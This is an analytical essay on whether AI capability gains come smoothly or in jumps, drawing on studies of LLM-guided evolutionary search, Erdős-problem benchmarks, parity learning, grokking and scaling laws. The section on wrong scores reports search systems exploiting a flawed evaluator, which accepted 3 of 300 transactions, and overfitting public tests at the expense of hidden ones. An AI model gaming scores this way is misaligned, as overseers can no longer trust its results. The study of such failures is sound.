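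They also tested the idea directly by letting a model that was worse at refining solutions, but had similar unaided skill, produce some of the offspring. As that model's share of the offspring grew, results got steadily worse on the 60-city route and one of the bin-packing tasks. The effect on prompt writing was weaker and less consistent.

The study by Zhang and colleagues is decent evidence that a better proposer makes a search smoother, but only for short searches on tasks with graded scores. The models are now old (the strongest included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3), each run tested only 300 candidates, and two repeats are too few to tell us much about rare events. Breakthroughs came mostly in the early generations, so the study can't show whether a search might improve suddenly after 10,000 candidates. The tasks were also forgiving. Almost any route through 60 cities can be made slightly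 shorter, whereas a learning algorithm with a missing part may not work at all. The study compared language models only with one another, so it did not measure how much smoother a search is with a language model than with random mutation.

Newer models have not always produced steady progress. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined 121 runs of 100 iterations each, using models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on mathematical constructions and competitive programming. They call the dominant pattern "jackpot-then-flat". The chain of parents from the starting program to the final best one had a median length of only six in mathematics and four in programming. Most of the budget went to branches that contributed nothing to the final best program.

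To test how much these gains depended on luck, Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 moments when a run had reached a new best score and gave a model the same prompt ten more times for each. The replays almost never produced the same program, but their median score was 76 percent of the original's. They conclude that the gains are broadly reproducible. I would make a weaker claim, because a program that scores 76 percent of a new record may score lower than the parent program did.

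A second test showed that the best score understated the progress the search had made. The researchers took programs from the middle of runs and used a standard tuning method to adjust the numerical settings in each, with only 24 evaluations. In 13 of 15 comparisons, the tuned program matched or beat the final result of the whole run. In the most extreme case, a run had reached 0.521 after 100 iterations, and tuning one of its intermediate programs gave 0.886.

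### What more compute buys

Researchers usually compare searches by the number of candidates they test, but some candidates take more compute to generate than others. An evolutionary search gives the language model a parent program and some earlier attempts, and this material grows during the run. Independent sampling requests a new program each time using only the task description.

Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, compared evolutionary search with independent sampling by counting tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Across 600 runs with GPT-5 mini, covering five tasks and three evolutionary methods, one evolutionary proposal used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, compared with 4,000 to 6,000 for an independent sample. Allowing both the same number of candidates therefore gave evolution about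 six times the compute.

The table shows evolution's best score divided by independent sampling's best score, with the range across the three methods. The transaction scheduling results leave out programs that skipped part of the task.

| Task | Same number of candidates | Same number of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn problem (spreading points so that no three form a small triangle) | 1.31–1.33 | 1.23–1.28 |
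| Planning data broadcasts | 1.02–1.06 | 0.99–1.05 |
| Packing circles in a square | 1.02–1.04 | 1.01–1.04 |
| Scheduling database transactions | 1.03–1.04 | 1.02–1.04 |
| Scheduling requests to language models | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On four of the five tasks, a chain of edits did at most about 5 percent better than fresh attempts on the same budget. The search needed few intermediate steps on those tasks because the model could get most of the way in one attempt. The exception was the Heilbronn problem, where editing a good program kept improving the result.

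None of the sampling results jumped near the end of the budget. The last doubling of the number of independent samples raised the best score by 0 to 3.6 percent, depending on the task. Evolution was still improving at that point, and the comparison covers only about a fifth of its logged candidates, so Oved and colleagues treat its margins as lower bounds.

They also summarise other work from 2026 that casts doubt on the advantage of elaborate searches. Beck, Ogren and Kobren argue that developers can drop the archive and just sample edits to the best verified solution. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada found that, on one task, using a fixed token budget for longer reasoning about each candidate worked better than testing more candidates. Gupta and colleagues varied the parts of such systems at matched budgets and found no combination that performed best in every case. If the search method matters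 this little, the model that proposes the candidates probably matters more.

### When the score is wrong

The most dramatic result in the token study came from an evaluator error. On transaction scheduling, one method's best program scored 5.06 times as high as independent sampling because the evaluator accepted a schedule with only 3 of the 300 transactions. When Oved and colleagues required all 300, the ratio fell to 1.02. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit. Search makes this problem worse than it would be for a single program, because a program with a successful exploit becomes a parent and spreads the exploit to later candidates.

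An evaluator that works correctly can also be too narrow. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored competitive-programming results on hidden tests and found that two of the four search systems had overfitted on at least 30 percent of their problems, meaning that the public score improved while the hidden score got worse. On one problem, two systems both improved their public scores, but on the hidden tests one gained about 1,600 rating points and the other lost about 1,600.

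Good evaluators take work to build. *AlphaEvolve* leaves out tasks that require manual experiments, because nothing can score them automatically. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, describes experts spending many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would lead the system to valid solutions. A search can therefore seem stuck until someone fixes its scoring rules, and then improve suddenly with the same model and compute.

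Mathematical proof avoids much of this, because a computer can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. But the checker only accepts or rejects a whole proof, whereas the graded score in the matrix search gave credit for partial progress. Writing a formal proof can also take far longer than finding the argument, so a system could have the right idea and still score zero. When an OpenAI model settled a famous question about distances between points in the plane, the written proof was 18 pages and a later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

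### 68 open problems at a fixed price

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five AI models 68 open conjectures posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, picked them as the hardest and most interesting of those still unsolved. Each model had one attempt, 72 hours and $300 per conjecture to produce a proof or disproof in Lean. The model worked as a single agent rather than an evolving population, but this is still a search in which a language model proposes and revises arguments and a program checks them.

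GPT-6 Astra, in a version from before its release, solved 2 of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. The researchers then gave Astra further attempts, often with more money and a different set-up, and it solved three more. Counting every attempt:

| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
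| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | – |

All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the benchmark run, so eleven times the spending produced two and a half times as many solutions. That return looks gradual, but the extra attempts were too unsystematic to fit a curve to. Adamczewski and Bloom call for a systematic study of how the number of solutions grows with the budget.

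Astra's chances of success were mostly near 0 or 100 percent. It solved two of the problems on every attempt and failed all 172 attempts at 56 others. If those 56 problems all had the same chance of being solved per attempt, that chance would very probably be below 2 percent. But Astra attempted each one only two to five times, so its chance on some of them could be well above 2 percent.

If every dollar spent on problem 126 had the same chance of producing a solution, the costs of the four successes would fall within such a narrow range only about one time in a hundred. The narrow range fits a search that has to complete many steps better than one that depends on a lucky hit. However, part of the cost is probably the routine work of writing the Lean proof, which would narrow the range even if the idea came by luck. The six costs for problem 74 are spread widely enough to be consistent with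 a constant chance of success per dollar.

### Does the jump move to the release of a new model?

A good proposer could make a search smoother by supplying intermediate candidates, each a modest improvement on the last. The strong models in the trajectory study worked this way, and so did evolution on the Heilbronn problem. But a better proposer also raises the chance of success on many problems at once, so a search could be smooth with any one model and still jump when its developers switch to the next.

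If a solution needs ten correct ideas and a model gets each one right 30 percent of the time, an attempt succeeds about 6 times in a million. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is then 0.06 percent. For a model that gets each idea right 60 percent of the time, that chance is 45 percent. The first model's results would have been nearly all failures, with no sign of this improvement.

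The Erdős results are some evidence of such a jump. After its benchmark run, Astra solved problems 74 and 126 in all eight further attempts, each for less than $300, which suggests a success rate of at least 69 percent. The four other models failed in all eight of their combined attempts at these two problems, which suggests an average rate below about 31 percent. But the gap was small on Epoch AI's general index of capabilities, where its *AI in math* puts Astra at 166, Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162.

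Quanta Magazine reported in 2026 that many mathematicians had hailed the year's results as a phase transition in what AI models can do in mathematics. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 68 Erdős problems, all of which were open in August 2026. People and AI systems had solved 17 of them by 29 October, many through OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs in October. These solutions did not come from runs with a fixed budget, so the count reflects more spending and more people trying as well as better models.

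Some of the apparent jump arises because nobody had tried the earlier models on the same problems. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that when GPT-5.4 Pro became the first AI to solve a problem in a different Epoch collection of open problems, three other models could also solve it at least some of the time. Similarly, after OpenAI announced in August 2026 that Astra had solved ten major open problems, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable proved one of the ten results in their ordinary chat interfaces, according to *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog. People chose that problem knowing that an AI could solve it, which makes the later successes less impressive, but those successes still show that the older models' chance of solving it had not been zero.

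I think the evidence supports both accounts, for different kinds of task. When the score is graded and the model is fixed, language-model search has mostly improved in small steps, and its largest reported leap was an exploit. When the score is pass or fail, a new model can take a search from almost never solving a problem to almost always solving it. Developers who tested a search only with last year's model could therefore be badly wrong about how it will perform with this year's. How wrong they are depends on how smoothly gradient-based training improves the model that proposes candidates.

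## Why can following a gradient give steadier progress than trial and error?

The earlier example of gradient-based training had one parameter and so one slope. A larger model has a slope for every parameter, and computing all of them takes only a few times as much work as running the model once. A pass-or-fail trial gives at most one bit of information. If one trial in a million succeeds, the average trial gives about 0.00002 bits, because nearly every trial fails, as expected.

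The gradient can be useful even while accuracy is flat. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 1 percent and some wrong answer 60 percent. A training step that raises the 1 percent to 2 percent leaves accuracy at zero, but the usual training error, −ln(probability of the right answer), falls from 4.6 to 3.9.

A tiny change to a model's parameters almost never changes its accuracy, so accuracy provides no useful gradient to follow. Developers therefore train on a smoother measure of error that tends to fall as accuracy rises. If nobody can write down such a measure, as when a checker only accepts or rejects a whole proof, they have to rely on some form of trial and error.

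### Learning a hidden parity

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) studied sparse parity, a problem that seems to offer no direction to follow. Each example is a list of n random values, each +1 or −1, and its label is the product of the values at k secret positions. The label therefore depends only on whether the number of −1s at those few positions is odd or even. The network has to work out from labelled examples which positions matter.

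With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible sets of secret values. A guess with two of the three right predicts the label no better than a coin toss, just as the ten-part design does nothing until every part is right. Many kinds of network still learned the task. Their accuracy typically stayed near 50 percent for a long time and then jumped to 100 percent.

That looks like a lucky hit, but several results count against luck:

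- In a million training runs, none finished almost at once. With random guessing, some would have.
- Runs that began with the same weights but saw different examples took similar times.
- Networks with up to 3 million neurons did not learn in proportion to their size, as they would if each neuron were making its own guesses. Extra neurons mainly made very slow runs rarer.

The waiting times therefore resemble those of the 25-step search, in which progress accumulates unseen, more than those of a lottery.

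### Where the signal comes from

In one simple case, a single neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. All its weights start at 1, and training rewards agreement between its output and the label. The slope for each weight depends on how strongly the product of the label and that weight's input is related to whether most inputs are positive. Multiplying by a secret input cancels it out of the label and leaves a product of k − 1 values, while multiplying by any other input gives a product of k + 1 values, which is more weakly related to the majority.

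With n = 101 and k = 2, the formula that Barak and colleagues use gives slopes of about 0.04 for the two secret inputs and 0.0004 for the rest. The random error in a slope averaged over 8,000 examples is about 0.008, so the two secret inputs stand out. With k = 4, the slopes for the secret inputs shrink to 0.0004, and finding those inputs takes about 10,000 times as many examples.

Training normally uses small batches, so each step gives the secret weights a weak push in the right direction along with a lot of noise. Over t steps, the total push grows in proportion to t, while the noise grows only as √t. Barak and colleagues tracked this with a hidden progress measure, the furthest any weight had moved from its starting value. This distance grew throughout the plateau in a way that noise alone could not explain.

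### How steady growth produces a leap

Barak and colleagues also analysed a simplified network in which they could calculate the whole course of training. It splits the inputs into k groups, each with one secret value, takes a weighted sum of each group and multiplies the sums together. With three groups, the secret weight in each group grows at a rate equal to the product of the other two. If all three start at 1, they stay equal, and their common size v follows

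dv/dt = v², so v = 1/(1 − t),

where t is the fraction of the training time that has passed. The other weights stay at their starting values of +1 or −1. With 10,000 inputs in each group, those weights add noise with a typical size of 100, which hides the secret value until v is of similar size.

| Training time elapsed | Size of secret weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 50.0% |
| 50% | 2 | 50.0% |
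| 90% | 10 | 50.0% |
| 97% | 33 | 50.9% |
| 99% | 100 | 66% |
| 99.5% | 200 | 93% |
| 99.7% | 333 | 99.9% |

Nothing in this calculation is random after the start. Accuracy jumps because the secret weights barely affect it until they are large, and because those weights grow faster as they get larger.

A plateau isn't inevitable, either. In some very wide networks whose neurons raised their input to the power k, the error fell steadily from the beginning. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) reports experiments in which a modified form of gradient descent solved parity problems after a few passes through the data, while the ordinary form went through a long plateau. Sudden learning on separate tasks can also average out, as it did in repeated sampling. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) describes one test in which a network learned many parities at different times,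 and the fall in the combined error was 22.6 times as wide as the typical fall on a single task.

Later work found that luck can also play a part in gradient training. Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, showed that when each neuron starts with only a few connections, a wider network is more likely to contain one that happens to start in a good position and can learn from fewer examples. They describe width in this setting as a parallel search, so training by gradients can also involve search.

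Parity is an artificial problem, but transformers, the type of network behind most language models, show similar hidden progress on other simple tasks. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, found that small transformers often learned part of a solution during a plateau. Their attention, which controls which parts of the input the model uses, was also slowly approaching the right pattern. Altering the attention directly changed the length of the plateau, which suggests that attention was the bottleneck. During these plateaus, the models also produced repetitive output, and their internal states became nearly alike. The researchers saw both features early in the training of the language models Pythia and OLMo.

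### Grokking

In parity learning, the network usually trains on new examples at every step. Grokking happens when a network trains repeatedly on a fixed set of examples. The network first memorises them while doing badly on new ones, and much later it rather suddenly starts doing well on new ones too.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. It trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs and soon got them all right. Its accuracy on the other pairs reached nearly 100 percent only after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training set.

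Nanda and colleagues examined the finished network and worked out how it adds. It treats each number as a position on a circle, like an hour on a 113-hour clock, and adds by rotating. It does this at five frequencies, each of which turns the circle by a different amount for each step from one number to the next. They used this finding to build two progress measures. *Restricted loss* is the network's error when its output keeps only the waves at those five frequencies, so it measures how well the rotation method works alone. *Excluded loss* is the error on the training examples when those waves are removed, so it measures how well the network would do without the method.

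| Phase | Epochs | Error on new pairs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | stays high | stays high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | stays high | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

The network built the rotation method during the second phase, while its scores on old and new pairs stayed flat. The jump came later, as it lost the memorised answers that had been interfering. Nanda and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The rotation method needs smaller weights than memorisation, so weight decay favours it. Without weight decay or something similar, their networks did not grok at all.

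Unlike the hidden progress in Ferguson and Ofria's evolving programs, progress in the grokking experiment was fairly smooth, and the researchers could measure it directly in each saved copy of the network. They could measure it only because they already had the finished network and knew its five frequencies. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, notes that researchers typically derive such measures from the finished network and then apply them to earlier copies. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their measures cannot predict when the jump will come, which limits their use as warnings.

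### When the gradient is nearly flat

Hidden progress made parity learning steadier than guessing but did not reduce the computation much. In the single-neuron example, finding the secret inputs takes on the order of n^(k−1) examples, and processing each example involves all n weights. The total work is on the order of n^k, about the same as trying every possible set of k inputs.

A result about *statistical queries* explains why gradient descent can't do much better. In this model of learning, the learner never uses individual examples. It asks for the average of some quantity over the data, such as one component of a gradient, and gets an answer that may be off by up to a tolerance τ. The argument for parity has three steps:

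1. Any two different parities are uncorrelated. As a result, if a query can only take values between −1 and 1, the squares of its correlations with all the parities add up to at most 1.
2. At most 1/τ² parities can therefore have a correlation larger than τ with the query. For all the others, the answer could be the same whichever of them was the true one.
3. Each query thus rules out at most about 1/τ² candidates, and the learner needs at least roughly τ² times the number of candidates.

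Choosing 10 secret values out of 100 gives about 17 trillion candidates. With a tolerance of 0.01, each query rules out at most 10,000 of them, so the learner needs more than a billion queries. A query can rule out far more candidates than a single guess, but measuring an average to within 0.01 takes about 10,000 examples, which cancels most of the advantage. This bound applies to gradient descent when its gradients are imprecise, as when it estimates them from limited data.

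Ordinary training got close to this bound in the small problems that Barak and colleagues tried, but fell further behind as n grew. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (2024) reports that a version of gradient descent that uses only the sign of each slope can match the bound.

Training can fail completely if the label depends on many values instead of a few. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017) explains that the gradient is then almost the same whichever parity is the right one. According to *Exploring Parity Challenges in Reinforcement Learning through Curriculum Learning with Noisy Labels* (2023), a network in those experiments did no better than chance once the strings reached 30 bits. The statistical-query bound shows only that each method fails on some parity. Shoshani and Shamir's *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*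 (2025) proves a stronger result, that training a network with one hidden layer by slightly noisy gradient descent produces nothing useful on any particular parity above a minimum size.

Some methods can learn a parity easily when the labels are correct. Each example gives an exact equation, and a computer can solve the equations in about n³ steps. The networks were not solving these equations, since some still learned when Barak and colleagues flipped 49 percent of the labels at random, which would make the equations useless. Learning was hard for the networks because they relied on averages that barely differ between candidates.

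A downhill path doesn't guarantee steady progress either. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) describes a tree-shaped model that can learn parity with no bad local minima in the way, but further progress may be very difficult once it has learned half the solution.

### Estimating a gradient from a population

Gradients and trials differ only in degree, because a search can estimate a gradient from trials. The one-parameter model from the start had a slope of −16 at w = 1. Its error is 14.44 at w = 1.1 and 17.64 at w = 0.9, and dividing the difference by 0.2 gives −16 again, so two evaluations are enough here to find the slope without calculus.

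*Evolution strategies* do this with many parameters at once. In each round, the search makes N copies of the model, adds random noise ε to the parameters of each copy and scores them. It then adjusts the original parameters θ by an average of the noise, weighted by the scores:

θ ← θ + α · (1/N) · Σ Rₙεₙ,

where Rₙ is the normalised score of copy n, with an average of zero across the population, and α sets the size of the step. Copies that score above average pull the parameters towards them, and copies that score below average push them away. The (1,λ) search described earlier keeps only its best child, so it uses much less of what the scores reveal.

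The gradient estimate improves as the population grows. With N copies, d parameters and small noise, about N/(N + d) of the update's squared length lies along the true gradient, and the rest is random error. For 30 copies and a billion parameters, that share is about 3 parts in 100 million. It rises smoothly with N, so the formula gives no reason to expect a threshold in population size.

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, got evolution strategies to work on large language models with only 30 copies, although the reasoning above suggests they should fail. They adjusted every parameter in seven existing models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, to solve a puzzle in which given numbers must be combined to reach a target. The smallest model went from 0.1 to 14.4 percent accuracy, and a 3-billion-parameter model went from 10 to 60.5 percent. The best results with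 reinforcement learning, the usual method for this stage of training, were 0.5 and 32.5 percent on the same two models. Reinforcement learning also estimates a gradient from scored attempts, but it varies the model's answers instead of its parameters.

These models had already had ordinary gradient training, which may have left many small changes that would improve them, so a search could succeed without estimating the full gradient well. Training a model from scratch seems harder. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) found that it required large populations and that methods using only two evaluations per step were unsuitable.

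Evolution strategies can also help when ordinary gradients are unavailable. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) used them to train models on how well their answers matched their separate statements about what they knew, a comparison that standard gradient training could not handle. But if every copy gets the same score, for example because they all fail a pass-or-fail test, the update is zero and the search is on a plateau.

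Steady progress therefore depends on how much information each evaluation gives about the direction of improvement. A search over programs can get more of this information without using a gradient. AlphaEvolve's evaluator gave partial credit for reaching a good result from some starting points, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's language model read a record of what had gone wrong. A gradient on a long parity problem, by contrast, provides almost no useful information, even though it contains millions of numbers.

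### Guess and check

Guess-and-check draws all of a network's weights at random, checks whether the network fits every training example, and starts again if it does not. It uses the least information of all because its trials are independent.

The number of attempts that trial and error needs rises very quickly with the amount of data. As *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024) points out, a random function fits n yes-or-no labels with probability 1/2ⁿ, which is about one in 4 billion for 32 examples. Random networks can do much better on simple tasks, because most of them compute simple functions.

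Surprisingly, networks found this way can also work on new examples. Chiang and colleagues reported this in 2022 and suggested that gradient descent might contribute little to how well networks generalise. *Neural Redshift* (2024) attributes their result to the same preference for simple functions, which comes from the design of the network. But in the experiments in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, gradient-trained networks generalised better, at least with up to 32 examples.

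Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, showed that the answer depends on the amount of data. They worked with small networks whose weights could take only two values, and used a guided random walk to estimate how accurate a typical network would be among all those that fit the training images perfectly. For one network design and images of handwritten digits, the results were:

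| Training images | Typical randomly chosen network | Trained by gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% |

The gap fell from 30 points to 13.5, and it also narrowed for the two other designs and for images of clothing. With more data, a network that fits the examples is more likely to be fairly good, however it was found. But finding one by pure guessing becomes impractical, so Pakman and colleagues needed a guided walk. Even that took up to three weeks for some of these small networks.

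## How smooth is progress when gradient-trained models are scaled up?

A small network trained with gradients on one task can plateau and then improve suddenly. But a large language model learns many things at once, and its average error falls regularly enough for developers to forecast it.

### The scaling law for loss

A language model trains by predicting the next token of a text, and its loss is the usual −ln(probability of the right token), averaged over the text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues, at DeepMind, trained more than 400 models and fitted the formula

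L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that remains however large the model, because text is partly unpredictable. They estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

For Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.25 = 1.99. With roughly the same compute, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens should reach 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. Hoffmann and colleagues trained that model, called Chinchilla, and it predicted text better than Gopher, even though the largest models used to fit the formula had only about 16 billion parameters.

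The formula has no threshold, since multiplying N by ten always cuts the second term by 54 percent. But it doesn't describe what a model can do. The fall from 1.99 to 1.94 means the typical probability given to the right token rises from 13.6 to 14.4 percent, which could come from slightly better guesses everywhere or from a few new abilities. The law also depends on a supply of fresh text. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) studies what happens when that text runs out, and assumes that rereading the same text does not teach a model additional rare skills.

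### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 Wei and colleagues drew attention to abilities that small models lacked and larger ones had. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they called an ability emergent if models perform at chance up to a certain scale and well above chance beyond it. Their examples included multi-step reasoning.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these leaps came from how the answers were scored. Exact match, for example, gives no credit to an answer with one wrong digit. When they rescored the same answers with smoother metrics, the leaps largely disappeared.

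Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found sudden gains that remained under continuous metrics. They tested saved copies of models from different points in training on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval. Accuracy stayed flat until the loss fell below a certain value and then improved. The probability given to the right option and the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the probabilities, followed the same pattern. This is decent evidence against the view that the choice of metric explains all sudden gains, though the threshold might mark when a model learns to answer in multiple-choice form rather than when it learns the subject. Du and colleagues proposed defining an emergent ability as one that models have at lower losses and lack at higher ones. A developer could then use the scaling law to forecast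 when a model will reach a given loss, but would know which loss matters only after some model had passed it.

In another reply, Lu and colleagues denied that the abilities were new. They explained them as a combination of memory, knowledge of language and learning from examples in the prompt, according to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025). *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, discusses whether an ability that grows continuously on a fine-grained metric should still count as emergent. For safety, the answer depends on how the ability is used. Someone who needs a working program gets no benefit from one that is 90 percent right, so gradual improvement at individual steps can still have sudden consequences. A finer metric helps people track that improvement beforehand.

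### Forecasting scores on tasks

Researchers often forecast a task score by predicting the loss from the compute and then the score from the loss, but the second step is less reliable. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data and found that task performance, suitably transformed, closely followed a straight line in only 39 percent of cases. Apparently harmless changes to the experimental set-up could completely change the trend. A straight-line forecast would have been unreliable in the other 61 percent, which included noisy and reversed trends as well as sudden leaps.

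Results are better under controlled conditions. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites work by Krajewski and colleagues in which accuracy often followed a simple power law in training compute and could be extrapolated reliably. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) reports a law that holds over three orders of magnitude in training compute and four in the length of the text supplied to the model, though the evidence comes from versions of Llama 2, an old model family. Other researchers first select groups of tasks that behave predictably, which improves the forecasts but leaves out the tasks most likely to cause a surprise.

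Developers also keep training a model after this first stage, for example on instructions and human preferences. As *Prescriptive Scaling* notes, this later training can shift task performance substantially without changing first-stage compute, so a forecast based only on that compute would miss the shift.

### Many small leaps under a smooth curve

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes an explanation for how the loss can improve smoothly when single abilities do not. In this model, knowledge consists of discrete chunks, or *quanta*, each of which a network either has or lacks. The network first learns the quanta that most often help to predict the training text.

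Suppose that the kth most useful skill matters with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+α), and that each skill lowers the loss by the same amount whenever it applies. After a model has learned the first n skills, the remaining avoidable loss is proportional to

Σ 1/k^(1+α) over all k > n ≈ 1/(α n^α),

which is a power law in n. If n grows in proportion to the number of parameters, the loss follows a power law in parameters too. The arithmetic resembles that of repeated sampling, where abrupt successes on separate problems also averaged out.

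If α = 0.5, a model with 10,000 skills that acquires one more cuts its remaining avoidable loss by one part in 20,000, which is too little to notice on a loss curve. But a skill's frequency in the training text is a poor guide to its importance, and the 10,001st skill could let the model find flaws in widely used software.

The evidence for the hypothesis is suggestive. Michaud and colleagues confirmed its prediction on toy datasets. They then used gradients to sort a language model's behaviour into skills, and tentatively found that the skills' frequencies roughly followed the power law the hypothesis requires. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the hypothesis predicts well how loss falls with the number of parameters, but usually underestimates how fast it falls with the number of training steps.

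Other studies have looked directly for sudden gains that are hidden in the average loss. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* cites a 2026 study by Kangaslahti and colleagues, who found such gains by measuring a language model's loss separately on different groups of examples. Earlier work linked a sudden improvement in models' ability to learn from their prompts to the appearance of induction heads, parts of a network that find an earlier occurrence of a pattern and copy what followed. But a sudden gain on one group of examples does not prove that the model learned one discrete skill, because several partial skills could have developed at the same time.

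The order in which models learn skills gives some warning of later gains. In one study that *Neural Dynamics* cites, language models learned component tasks before the tasks that combined them, much as Avida's programs could perform several simpler functions before EQU. The original hypothesis doesn't include such dependencies, since it ranks skills only by how often they are useful.

### Reinforcement learning at scale

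Developers now spend large amounts of compute on reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own scored attempts. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, looked for a law for this stage. A power law fitted poorly, so they used an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

Here R is the pass rate after compute C, R₀ is the starting rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Going from 10 to 90 percent of the gain takes 81^(1/B) times as much compute, which is 81 times for B = 1 and 9 times for B = 2. Improvement with B = 1 is therefore more gradual than with a single lucky hit, where going from 10 to 90 percent takes 22 times as much compute.

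The work used more than 400,000 GPU hours, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated. When a model trained on both mathematics and code, the same S-shape held for each separately. A much larger model overtook one with 8 billion parameters after a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute, so a curve fitted to one model does not carry over to another.

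The fits also leave out the start of training, when a plateau would harm a forecast most, because Khatri and colleagues began them after about 1,500 GPU hours. They measured the average pass rate on 1,000 held-out problems of the same kind as the training problems. Like the loss, that average can hide abrupt learning on individual problems, and it can't be used to forecast performance on a different kind of task.

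*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared the S-curve with a simpler law in which performance rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. Both fitted the observed part of training almost perfectly. Extrapolations up to twice the compute were highly reliable for mathematics and average scores, but varied more for coding and planning.

Two curves can nearly match over such a range and then diverge. In this made-up example, the S-curve has R₀ = 20 percent, A = 60 percent, B = 1 and C_mid = 10,000 GPU hours, and the straight line touches it at the midpoint.

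| GPU hours | S-curve | Straight line in log compute |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 33.3% | 33.1% |
| 10,000 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 20,000 | 46.7% | 46.9% |
| 100,000 | 56.4% | 63.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 59.6% | 86.1% |

A developer with data up to 20,000 hours could not tell which curve was right, though one predicts a modest gain from a hundredfold increase in compute and the other a large one. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, the levelling-off usually begins at far more compute than most projects can afford.

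### A steady index and a steep benchmark

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen in a nearly straight line by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering). GPT-6 Astra was a fair test of this trend because Epoch collected the trend data two days before OpenAI released the model. Extending the line to the release date gave a score of 165.3, with a 90 percent prediction interval from 162.0 to 170.8. Astra scored 166, though scores shift by about a point between editions of the index. The forecast was good but not very precise, since the interval spans seven to eight months of progress at the current rate.

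The index's slope has changed sharply once. Models without this kind of reasoning improved by only 6 points a year, and extending their trend to September 2026 gives about 145, which would have been about 20 points too low. In a separate analysis using data from further back, Epoch AI dates the change to April 2024, when the rate rose from about 8 points a year to about 15, and notes that this roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning.

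ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games with no instructions, looks very different. Players must work out both the rules and the goal. People can solve all the games. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, compares models from different companies using a *standard harness*. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and controls what it can carry over from one move to the next.

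| 2026 | Best ARC-AGI-3 score reported | Model | Best ECI score so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 0.5% | Claude Opus 4.6 | 158.6 |
| July | 30.2% | Claude Opus 5 | 162.5 |
| September | 62.7% | GPT-6 Astra | 166 |
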